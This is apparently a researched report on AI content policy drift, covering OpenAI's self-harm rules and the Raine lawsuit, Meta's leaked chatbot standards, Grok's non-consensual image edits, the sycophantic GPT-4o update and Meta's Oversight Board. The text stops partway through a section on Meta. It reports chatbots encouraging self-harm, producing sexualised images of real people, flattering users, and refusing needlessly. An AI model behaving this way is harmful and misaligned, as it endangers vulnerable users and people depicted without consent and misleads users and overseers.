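# Do Oversight Boards, Transparency Reports and Third-Party Audits Stop AI Content Policies from Drifting?

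## What is content policy drift, and what would it take to stop it?

A content policy is the set of rules on what people may ask of an AI system and what the system may produce, and the instructions for applying them. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish part of their policies and keep the rest internal. The rules cover subjects like sexual material, weapons, medical advice and election campaigning, and they change often. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has fourteen entries since February 2021.

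Content policy drift is a change over time in the written rules, their enforcement or the model's behaviour without an open decision, a public explanation and a check. It often leaves an enforcement gap, which is a difference between a published rule and what the company or its model does. The three main safeguards that critics and companies have proposed are oversight boards, transparency reports and third-party audits. Most experience with them comes from social media platforms, which faced the same problem with users' posts some years earlier.

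### How a rule reaches a user

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help breaking into a computer network. Several layers of policy bear on the reply.

The outermost layer is the usage policy, the rules a company sets for its users and business customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds anyone who submits inputs to Claude, including the customers of firms that build Claude into their products. It bans unauthorised hacking but allows security testing that the system's owner has approved. Anthropic may warn people who break the rules, slow or limit their access, or cut them off.

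A model specification states how a company wants its model to behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents but have little independent guidance on how to write them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. A hard rule bars the model from helping with a bomb, but the rule against abuse is a default, so the model can jokingly insult a user who asks it to.

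Both documents affect the model only through training, which is imprecise. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so some mismatch is deliberate. The company gives three other reasons why its models depart from the text: training sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident, it cannot cover every situation users bring, and a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then act differently when circumstances change.

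Filters and human reviewers operate outside the model. Anthropic runs real-time safeguards that block some outputs, and it acknowledges that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. Security professionals doing lawful work may be blocked, and they can apply for adjusted access. Answers can also vary with a user's saved instructions, the chatbot's memory of past conversations, a developer's instructions and special protections for minors. OpenAI grants approved partners case-by-case exceptions to its rules, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with governments.

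Outsiders see only some of this. In March 2026, OpenAI released teen safety rules that other developers could paste into their products. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) noted that these rules did not reflect the full extent of OpenAI's internal policies. Someone who reads everything a company publishes may still not know which rule its reviewers apply.

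### Three kinds of drift

Drift is easiest to find when a company revises the policy's text. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) barred "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The version in force since 20 November 2026 refers instead to "high-stakes actions", which include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps. The rule seems to reach further than it did, although the changelog lists the change as a clarification. OpenAI gave about a month's notice and told users in *We’re updating our Usage Policies* (2026) that the old version would apply until the new one took effect. Anyone who has both versions can spot such a change in minutes, whatever the company calls it. Some old versions are still available, such as Anthropic's September 2023 policy, which the company keeps in a public archive.

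Enforcement of a content policy can become weaker or stricter while its wording stays the same. Until October 2022, developers who built an application on OpenAI's models had to submit it and wait for approval. OpenAI dropped the wait that month and the registration requirement in November, and turned to automated and manual monitoring. A ban on spam could stay word for word the same through such a change, but a spammer would only have to avoid detection after launch instead of getting past a reviewer beforehand. OpenAI publicly recorded its change, but a company could loosen a filter or halve its team of reviewers without leaving any public record.

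A model's behaviour can also change without anyone deciding to change the rule. A company might train a new model to write better code and find that it refuses more questions about drugs than its predecessor did, or fewer. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely six OpenAI models followed the Spec. They used 596 short test conversations, each tied to a particular clause, and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent.

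That last drop is weak evidence of drift. Two points on 596 prompts is about twelve replies, which chance could easily produce, and the grader was also the top-scoring model. The evidence for a gap between text and behaviour is stronger. The best performer still failed on about one prompt in nine, and these were simple everyday requests with no tricks. This figure does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, though, because Guo and Wolfe did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often people make such requests.

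An announced change may or may not count as drift. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document and asked the public where they disagreed with it.

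In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger outside the company, worked through the differences between the old and new versions and regretted one change in particular. OpenAI had moved the section on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from "root" level, which users cannot override, to "user" level, which they can. OpenAI listed the move in its changelog, and it may change little in practice, since users already had some say over side effects. Still, few ordinary users would have found or understood it without help.

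### Good reasons for changing a rule

A content policy that never changed would be a bad one. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) has two stated purposes, to keep the rules from being overly restrictive and to strengthen protections for users. Needless refusals are a problem too. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and a reply that first demands an ethical justification counts as a violation. Outside advice can also justify a change, and OpenAI drew on existing research and external organisations for its teen-safety rules.

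New products need new rules too. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) attributes its revisions to user feedback, product changes, regulation and the company's enforcement priorities. One of the product changes was the spread of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. But the listed reasons are broad enough to explain almost any revision. The update also "clarified" the requirements for high-risk uses such as legal and financial work, which include human oversight and telling people that AI was involved. These requirements would apply only when the output reached consumers, not in dealings between businesses. Business customers probably welcomed the precision, though a critic could as easily call the change a loosening of the rules.

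Rules and models can also drift towards too much restriction, which may be harder to notice because users who get a refusal often just give up. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested for this by prompting ten models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Board, an independent body that reviews content decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, concluded that leading models could be restricting their users' free expression, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. The Board openly wants AI companies to use its services, so it has something to gain from finding a problem. Its tests therefore need a close look, though this is hardly a reason to dismiss them.

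### What the three safeguards can see and do

An oversight board is a body outside ordinary management that reviews a company's decisions or policies. Its powers may be binding or only advisory, and the difference is large. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* puts Meta's Oversight Board in the same category as a Microsoft committee that advises the company's leadership. A board sees what the company opens to it. The Oversight Board's *Working in Partnership* defines independent oversight as companies opening their internal processes and inviting outsiders to review their decisions.

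The company under review normally pays for the oversight. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), who are members of Meta's Oversight Board, therefore call for irrevocable funding and fixed terms for members, whom the company could remove only for cause. The Board can order Meta to take down or restore an individual post, but it can only recommend changes to the policy behind the post, and Meta must reply to those recommendations. Drift is usually a problem with the policy or its application across millions of cases, which the Board's binding power does not cover. As of July 2026, no company other than Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board.

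A transparency report is a company's periodic publication of figures and facts about its rules and how it enforces them. The company pays for the report, its staff write it, and it chooses what to count. The report can't force the company to change anything, though bad figures can embarrass it. AI companies also publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or lets readers tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

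In a third-party audit, an outside body uses non-public information to examine whether a company's claims and practices meet a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see inside the models and the training process, read governance records and interview staff. Most outside assessments today rely on public information and publicly available products. When a company allows more access, it is usually under a private contract, and the company can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The company also commonly pays the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. An auditor can report a failure but can't make anyone fix it unless a contract, a regulator or a law provides that power.

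Audits have two further weaknesses against drift. First, their findings can quickly go out of date. Brundage and colleagues write that a conclusion that was accurate when it was reached can mislead within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and users' habits all keep changing. Second, audits may not examine the content policies that are drifting. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes outside assessors who confirm a developer's tests, run their own or provide expertise the developer lacks, mostly on extreme dangers such as biological weapons. An assessor could do all of that well without checking whether the model now refuses political satire more often. Brundage and colleagues include a wider range of harms, such as the facilitation of self-harm.

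### A test in five steps

Stopping drift takes more than noticing it. Someone has to carry a change through five steps:

1. **Detect** the change in text, enforcement or behaviour.
2. **Disclose** it to people outside the team that made it.
3. **Judge** whether it is justified, against a stated standard.
4. **Compel** a correction if it is not.
5. **Verify**, from outside the company, that the correction happened and lasted.

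A safeguard that stops after disclosure or judgment only documents a gap. Closing the gap requires every step in the chain, though different bodies can carry out different steps.

A hypothetical company has an image generator and a published rule that bans realistic pictures of a real person without that person's consent. A filter scores each request and blocks any above a threshold. Users complain that it rejects innocent pictures, including couples' own wedding portraits, and an engineer raises the threshold. The complaints stop and more abusive requests get through, but the published rule doesn't change.

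A researcher detects the change by sending the same 200 requests every month, all for pictures of people who have not consented. The filter blocked 190 of them in February but only 150 in April. The researcher cannot see the filter's threshold, so cannot tell whether the filter, a new model or something else caused the drop. An auditor with access to the company's records could find the cause quickly, if an audit were under way.

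The researcher publishes the counts. The company's next transparency report also shows fewer blocked requests, which is weak evidence by itself because fewer people may have asked for the pictures. When journalists press the company, it confirms the March change and gives its reason. The gap is now public, but the generator still makes the pictures.

A review board then takes up the case. The company has a fair point about the wedding portraits, but the board finds that the new threshold breaks the promise about consent. If the board can apply only the company's own rule, the company can win by rewriting the rule to fit the filter. Yoshino and Lemos want a standard that a company cannot change for day-to-day convenience, and suggest international human rights law. OpenAI lists the ability to revise the Model Spec among its criteria of success, while hoping to avoid "an unstable moving target".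 The two aims are compatible if the reviewer's standard stays fixed and the company amends its own rule in public.

A board with binding power over the policy can give the company thirty days to either restore the protection or change the rule openly and defend the change. If the board's power is only advisory, the company can ignore its request and leave the threshold unchanged. A regulator or a court might then compel the company to act.

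Suppose the company gives way, lowers the threshold again, adds a way for people to prove consent, and announces that it has fixed the problem. The researcher reruns the 200 requests and counts 188 blocks. An auditor confirms that the fix covers all users, not just the researcher's account. Both repeat their checks three months later, after the next model update, and the gap then counts as closed. If nobody had checked the company's claim, the gap would count only as documented.

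## How have AI companies' content rules drifted, and who noticed?

Lawyers, journalists and ordinary users exposed the four cases of drift in this section. The cases involve OpenAI's rules on self-harm, Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, the chatbot Grok's editing of people's photographs, and an update that led ChatGPT to flatter users.

### OpenAI's rules on self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that the company had rushed GPT-4o to market without enough testing. In October, the *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, also alleged that OpenAI had twice removed protections for suicidal users to keep people talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI had published all three versions of the rules, so anyone can check much of this allegation against the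 texts.

The oldest version of OpenAI's guidelines dates from July 2022. In it, OpenAI instructed the people who helped train ChatGPT to answer requests for inappropriate content, which included hate, malware and self-harm, with a refusal such as "I can't answer that". OpenAI published the guidelines in February 2023, and Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, compared the prescribed answers to the way politicians dodge hard questions.

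The Raines' lawyers say the guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse "any discussion of suicide or self-harm", but the passage they quote covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". A request for a story glorifying an eating disorder clearly falls under it. The passage gives no clear instruction for answering a teenager who writes that life feels meaningless, since he hasn't asked for such content.

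It is also unclear how long ChatGPT kept giving flat refusals. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to shift into "supportive, empathic language". OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so. If that account is accurate, the practice changed more than a year before the written rule did, which would itself be drift.

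The first rewrite came on 8 May 2024, five days before OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the assistant should give people with mental health troubles a space "to feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, and offer crisis resources where applicable. It should also "not change or quit the conversation". The lawyers argue that this change made engagement "the primary directive" and put the ban on encouraging self-harm second.

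The document's structure suggests otherwise. OpenAI put the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm among its hard rules. It put the advice about staying in the conversation among its defaults and added a reminder there that the ban applied. The lawyers have a stronger case when they object to the combination. A model with these instructions must stay on the subject without making matters worse, but no instruction covers what it should do once the conversation itself is making matters worse.

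It is also unclear whether the May 2024 text shaped GPT-4o. The lawyers allege that OpenAI used it to "reprogram" ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in the document that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts of the text drew on older training instructions. OpenAI's training records could settle the question, but outsiders have not seen them.

OpenAI rewrote its rules a second time on 12 February 2025. The lawyers say that it took suicide and self-harm off its list of "disallowed content" and moved them to a section called "Take extra care in risky situations", where the model need only "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". The Model Spec of that date does list self-harm in that section, while its disallowed list covers content such as sexual material involving minors, weapons instructions and targeted political manipulation.

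But the "extra care" section also has a rule headed "Do not encourage self-harm". The rule repeats the 2024 ban and gives a request for suicide methods as an example of what to refuse. Its "platform" status makes it a hard rule too. Later in the complaint, the lawyers concede that this ban existed and argue that OpenAI knew it did not work. But their press summary, *News Alert* (2025), wrongly claims that OpenAI downgraded "the prohibition on encouragement" to mere advice to take care.

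One instruction did move in the direction the lawyers object to, from "should not change or quit the conversation" to "should never". The February text also has an example in which a user writes that they might kill themselves. OpenAI marked a reply that began "I am not a therapist" as a violation, even though the reply went on to name a crisis line.

OpenAI said in a note added to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that the February update was meant to let people customise its models and explore ideas "without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping guardrails against real harm. These general reasons do not explain why self-harm needed a new heading.

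There is a serious clinical case against chatbots flatly refusing to discuss suicide. Crisis lines train their counsellors to ask about it directly and to stay with the caller. In a 2014 review of 13 studies, published in *Psychological Medicine*, Dazzi and colleagues found none that showed a statistically significant rise in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked, despite a long-standing fear that asking plants the idea. A chatbot that ends the conversation at the first mention of suicide could leave someone feeling more alone, and possibly less willing to tell anyone else.

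But that research concerns questions from clinicians and researchers, so it does little to justify a chatbot that talks with a teenager for hours a day. The Raines' lawyers cite a September 2025 open letter in which a group of clinicians proposed something in between. ChatGPT would respond to any suicidal thought by immediately saying that it is not human and cannot provide the support the person needs, and would direct them to someone they trust or to the 988 crisis line. This reply is much warmer than "I can't answer that" and rather close to the one OpenAI had marked as a violation.

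The wording of the rules may matter less to this case than the lawyers suggest. They quote replies in which ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam and offered to help him write a suicide note. If the quoted logs are accurate and fairly presented, GPT-4o was breaking OpenAI's rules, whichever of the three versions it had learned from.

OpenAI has admitted a general weakness of this sort. In a post published on the day of the lawsuit, it wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", so a model that first suggests a suicide hotline might, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have stopped. The lawyers also cite test results in the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published in August 2025, four months after Adam's death. On a test about self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100 percent with single prompts but 73.5 percent in conversations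 of several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts before releasing it.

The effect of the February 2025 wording on Adam is harder to establish. By the lawyers' count, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 a day in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 to 17 percent. The timing fits their theory, but it would fit equally well if his condition was worsening for other reasons. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether or when the February text reached the model he was using.

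OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it called the death a tragedy that was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. NBC News reported that OpenAI also argued Adam had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid users from bypassing the safeguards. The family's lawyers reply that the chatbot often gave no warning.

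No court has yet decided between these accounts. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge joined the Raine case with 12 others for shared handling on 30 January 2026. By July there were about two dozen suits. Plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). The litigation could last for years. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits in the same week that eight state attorneys general brought the cases described in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*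 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

OpenAI has changed a good deal since the first complaint, but it has not brought back refusals. It introduced parental controls in September 2025. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI announced that it would test every new model for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. It also reported that, in its own automated evaluations, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 percent of difficult self-harm conversations, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025 extended the self-harm rule to delusions and mania. Earlier that month, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions. In the same post, he promised erotica for verified adults.

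Both rewrites of the self-harm rule were public from the first day, but the Raines' lawyers did not compare them until October 2025, 17 months after the first and eight months after the second. In their original complaint, they had criticized the Model Spec as rushed and contradictory but not alleged that OpenAI had removed earlier protections.

### Meta's chatbot standards

Nobody outside Meta could have made that kind of comparison for its chatbots, because the detailed rules were internal. On 14 August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined the chatbot behaviour that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

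Under these standards a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It could also write statements demeaning people for characteristics such as race, or produce false information about a public figure if it added that the information was untrue. The standards included a caveat that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal or even preferable.

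Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. It is hard to see how several departments and an ethicist all missed worked examples on such a subject, though an error is possible in a document of that length. Meta has not explained how the passages got in.

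Meta has not said when the rules were added either, so we don't know how long they went undetected. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Employees told the newspaper that Meta had loosened its internal limits to allow romantic role-play, under pressure from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to make the bots more engaging. Meta disputed that account of Zuckerberg's role and dismissed the newspaper's tests as manufactured, but added some restrictions. Four months later, a leaked document showed that a written rule had allowed some of this behaviour.

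Unlike the looser hate speech rules that Meta announced in January 2025, the chatbot standards were secret. A parent reading Meta's published policies in early 2025 could not have learned what the chatbot standards allowed.

Meta did more than delete a few lines. At the end of August 2025 it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or hold romantic conversations with teenagers. It announced parental controls in October and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. The company was acting under political pressure, since US senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the day after the Reuters story.

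The correction was difficult to check. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised standards, and when the story ran, Meta had not changed some other passages the reporter had asked about. Some weeks later, *Business Insider* obtained newer guidelines for Meta's contractors, which banned romantic role-play involving minors. This second leak confirmed that the text had improved, but not that the chatbots followed it.

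### Grok and photographs of real people

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers requests in public on the social network X. By 2025 xAI's acceptable use policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, but enforcement looked weak well before the scandal. In August 2025 a journalist at *The Verge* tried a new "spicy" setting in Grok's video generator and got a topless video of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity.

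In late December 2025, X gave its users an easy way to have Grok edit any photograph on the site. Many of them asked it to undress women, and sometimes children, and Grok posted the results in public under the original pictures. The written ban on such images had not changed, but the new feature made it far easier to break, and xAI's safeguards did not stop people from doing so.

The women in the photographs were among the first to complain, and journalists and campaigners soon began to measure the problem. On 2 January 2026 Reuters reviewed ten minutes of public requests and found 102 attempts to have Grok put people into bikinis, at least 21 of which Grok complied with fully. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some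 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes images of people in swimwear, and the group did not see the users' requests, so it could not tell how many of the images showed real people who had not consented.

X first held users responsible, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. When the British government threatened action, Musk accused it of looking for an excuse for censorship. On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in public replies. A spokesman for the British prime minister called this insulting to victims, saying it turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

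Governments moved unusually fast. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. On 14 January, California's attorney general announced another investigation, and X said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users, paying or not. The sequence strongly suggests that outside pressure produced the change, because more than two weeks of complaints alone had less effect.

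Reuters then tested the fix, which only the company had confirmed. Nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented or would be humiliated. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 in a second round in late January. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or similar requests. X had largely stopped Grok's public account from posting such images, but users could still get them in a private chat.

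The official response continued after press coverage declined. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within a few weeks, once X had given them assurances. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, partly to find out whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's new functions before releasing them. Ireland's data protection regulator followed in February. In March a Dutch court ordered xAI to stop Grok from producing such images of people in the Netherlands. Unlike X's own promises, the order carried a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance.

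### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within a day or two, users posted examples of absurd flattery. The model praised a deliberately ridiculous business idea and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking their medication.

OpenAI's rules had forbidden sycophancy for more than two months. The Model Spec of February 2025 has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", in which OpenAI wrote that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Users could override the rule by asking for flattery, but these users had not asked. The model's behaviour drifted from the rule without any change to the text, and nobody at OpenAI had intended it to.

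OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. The company refines its models by scoring their answers and training them to give more of the kind that score well. For this update it had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the new score had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. It also believed that the chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

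OpenAI had some warning, because several expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It had also not announced the update properly, because it expected the effects to be subtle.

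Altman acknowledged the problem on 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat concerns about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when its metrics are good.

Outsiders could check OpenAI's repair more easily than Meta's, because anyone with an account could talk to the restored model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, ran tests in May 2025 and concluded that the problem was far from fixed. In some tests, the model now tended to disagree with the user instead. The extreme flattery was gone, but OpenAI did not have precise control over the trait.

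In the Raine case, the family's lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence about the model Adam used. But OpenAI was describing the update of 25 April, two weeks after he died. Earlier versions of GPT-4o may well have been too agreeable, but this admission does not prove it.

| Case | Kind of drift | Who detected it | Time to detection | Correction | Part played by a board, report or audit |
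|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on self-harm | Two changes to the written rule; the model also appears to have broken all versions of it | The Raine family's lawyers | 17 months for the first change, eight for the second | New tests, parental controls and a wider rule; no return to refusals | The GPT-5 system card showed weaker results in long conversations, but only after Adam's death |
| Meta's chatbot standards | A permissive internal rule that the public could not see | The *Wall Street Journal* for the behaviour, Reuters for the rule | Unknown; the rule came out four months after the behaviour | Passages removed; teenagers' access to AI characters suspended | None known |
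| Grok's image editing | Weak enforcement of an existing ban after a new feature | People in the photographs, other X users and journalists | Days | Public image editing restricted; Reuters still obtained images in private chats | None known in detection; regulators and a court applied pressure |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Changed behaviour under an unchanged rule | ChatGPT users | One or two days | Previous version restored within days; Adler still found problems | None known |

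## Has Meta's Oversight Board held the company to its rules?

Most of what we know about oversight boards for online content comes from one company. Facebook, later renamed Meta, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, when it faced public anger over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and over hate speech on its platform during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, argued that Facebook should not make "so many important decisions about free expression and safety" alone. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. By its own count, it had 20 members in July 2026.

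### How the Board works

A case usually starts with one post. Someone who disagrees with how Meta handled a post can appeal to the Board within 15 days of the company's final decision, according to a guide by Lawfare, a legal affairs publication. Meta can also refer cases to the Board. The Board chooses which cases to hear and looks for those that raise wider questions about free expression or how Meta enforces its policies.

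The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists three kinds of ruling, all binding. A standard decision is a full review with recommendations. An expedited decision deals with an emergency and takes no more than 30 days. A summary decision covers a post on which Meta reversed its decision after the Board picked the case, so Meta sometimes finds its mistake only because of the Board's review. In a recent case, Meta promised to comply within seven days and to act on identical posts in the same context where it could.

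The Board judges each post against Meta's policies, stated values and human rights commitments, so it can disagree with a rule as well as with how Meta applied it. In 2025 it found that two posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag broke a Meta rule on hateful ideologies, but let them stay up on free expression grounds.

When the Board recommends a rule change, Meta must respond publicly within 60 days but may refuse it. Meta can also request a policy advisory opinion, which is general advice on a question the company writes. Until 2026, users could appeal decisions about posts but not account penalties such as suspensions. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* reported that the Board planned to test account reviews that year.

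No government gave the Board its authority, so its rulings are "binding" only in the sense that Meta has promised to obey them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, describes the Board as "a made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator", whose rulings "technically bind no one". Even so, the Board, which often complains about Meta, says the company has so far honoured its rulings on posts and has always replied to its recommendations.

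Several arrangements protect the members from pressure. Meta's *Oversight Board Facts* says that the company cannot fire them and that its current and former employees cannot join. Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust and cannot take money back over a decision it dislikes. It committed $130 million at launch, $150 million in 2022 and, in 2024, at least $30 million a year for three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

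Tolomia (2026) reports in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that the Board had received more than $280 million and issued over 200 binding rulings by May 2026. Those rulings apply only to particular posts, so the Board can influence drift mainly through its recommendations.

### What Meta did with the recommendations

Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), written for Meta, counts 326 recommendations that the company had answered by the end of 2025. The Oversight Board's review of its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, reports that Meta has implemented 75 percent of the Board's recommendations.

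The review also reports some measured effects. During Iran's 2022 protests, Meta treated the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" as a threat against the country's supreme leader, because it can mean "death to Khamenei". The Board argued that protesters were using it to mean "down with Khamenei", and Meta agreed to allow it. Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29 percent, measured across the same pages, groups and accounts.

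Meta removed posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", near the name of a person or group on its list of dangerous organisations. It told the Board that the word accounted for more removals than any other. After Meta adopted most of the Board's advice, the number of daily posts that contained the word and drew more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5 percent.

These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group. Counting the same accounts each time rules out new accounts as the cause, but a change in the news could still have made people use the slogan more. More posts also don't necessarily mean better decisions, since some of the additional "shaheed" posts may praise violence. Still, both counts rose, as one would expect if Meta had stopped removing legitimate speech.

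Other changes are easier to attribute to the Board because they altered Meta's procedures. Since 2024 Meta has told users which policy they allegedly broke when it acts against their posts. People who commit a first minor violation can now complete a short lesson instead of receiving a strike on their account, and nearly three million people began the lesson over three months in early 2025.

Meta also changed cross-check, its programme for giving prominent users' posts extra review before removing them. Some posts that broke the rules had stayed up for weeks or months while awaiting this review. Meta reported that the time needed to resolve 90 percent of these reviews fell by 96 percent between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023.

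### What counts as implemented

Meta and the Board track the Board's recommendations separately. Meta gives each one a commitment level, such as "implementing in part", and a status, such as "complete". In the appendix to its report for the second half of 2025, Meta lists 89 entries and marks 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and two as needing no further updates. The appendix leaves out most of the older recommendations, so these proportions can't be compared with the Board's 75 percent.

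"Complete" means Meta considers its work finished, even if it has done much less than the Board asked for. The Board often states in advance what it will accept as implementation. In the four examples below, Meta chose the labels "implementing in part" and "complete", and said it would give no further updates. CrowdTangle was a research tool that Meta replaced with its Content Library.

| What the Board recommended | The Board's test | Meta's answer |
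|---|---|---|
| Give former CrowdTangle users quick access to the Content Library | A full list of those users and their waiting times, with at least 75 percent waiting three weeks or less | Launched a new application portal; refused to share the list, citing privacy |
| Make the Content Library at least as useful as CrowdTangle | A survey in which at least 75 percent of users say they can carry on with their research or do new work | Pointed to user feedback and a public log of changes; mentioned no survey |
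| Study whether penalties deter accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation | Research shared with the Board and a published summary | Pointed to internal work and to other published updates |
| Report governments' requests to remove health misinformation | A separate section in Meta's enforcement report | Pointed to existing reports and case studies |

Meta openly acknowledges that it did only part of what the Board wanted, and privacy is a fair reason not to hand over a list of researchers. But anyone who takes "complete" to mean that Meta fully complied will overestimate the Board's influence.

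The Board's own count should be more reliable because its data team uses a separate method, asks Meta for proof and publishes its assessments. But the Board acknowledges that it still depends on Meta for much of the information. The five-year review also doesn't divide the 75 percent into full and partial implementation.

A percentage also gives every recommendation the same weight, whether the Board asked for a one-word change or a worldwide human rights study. It covers only subjects on which the Board has made a recommendation, so it doesn't change if Meta rewrites a policy without consulting the Board.

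### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts. A note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

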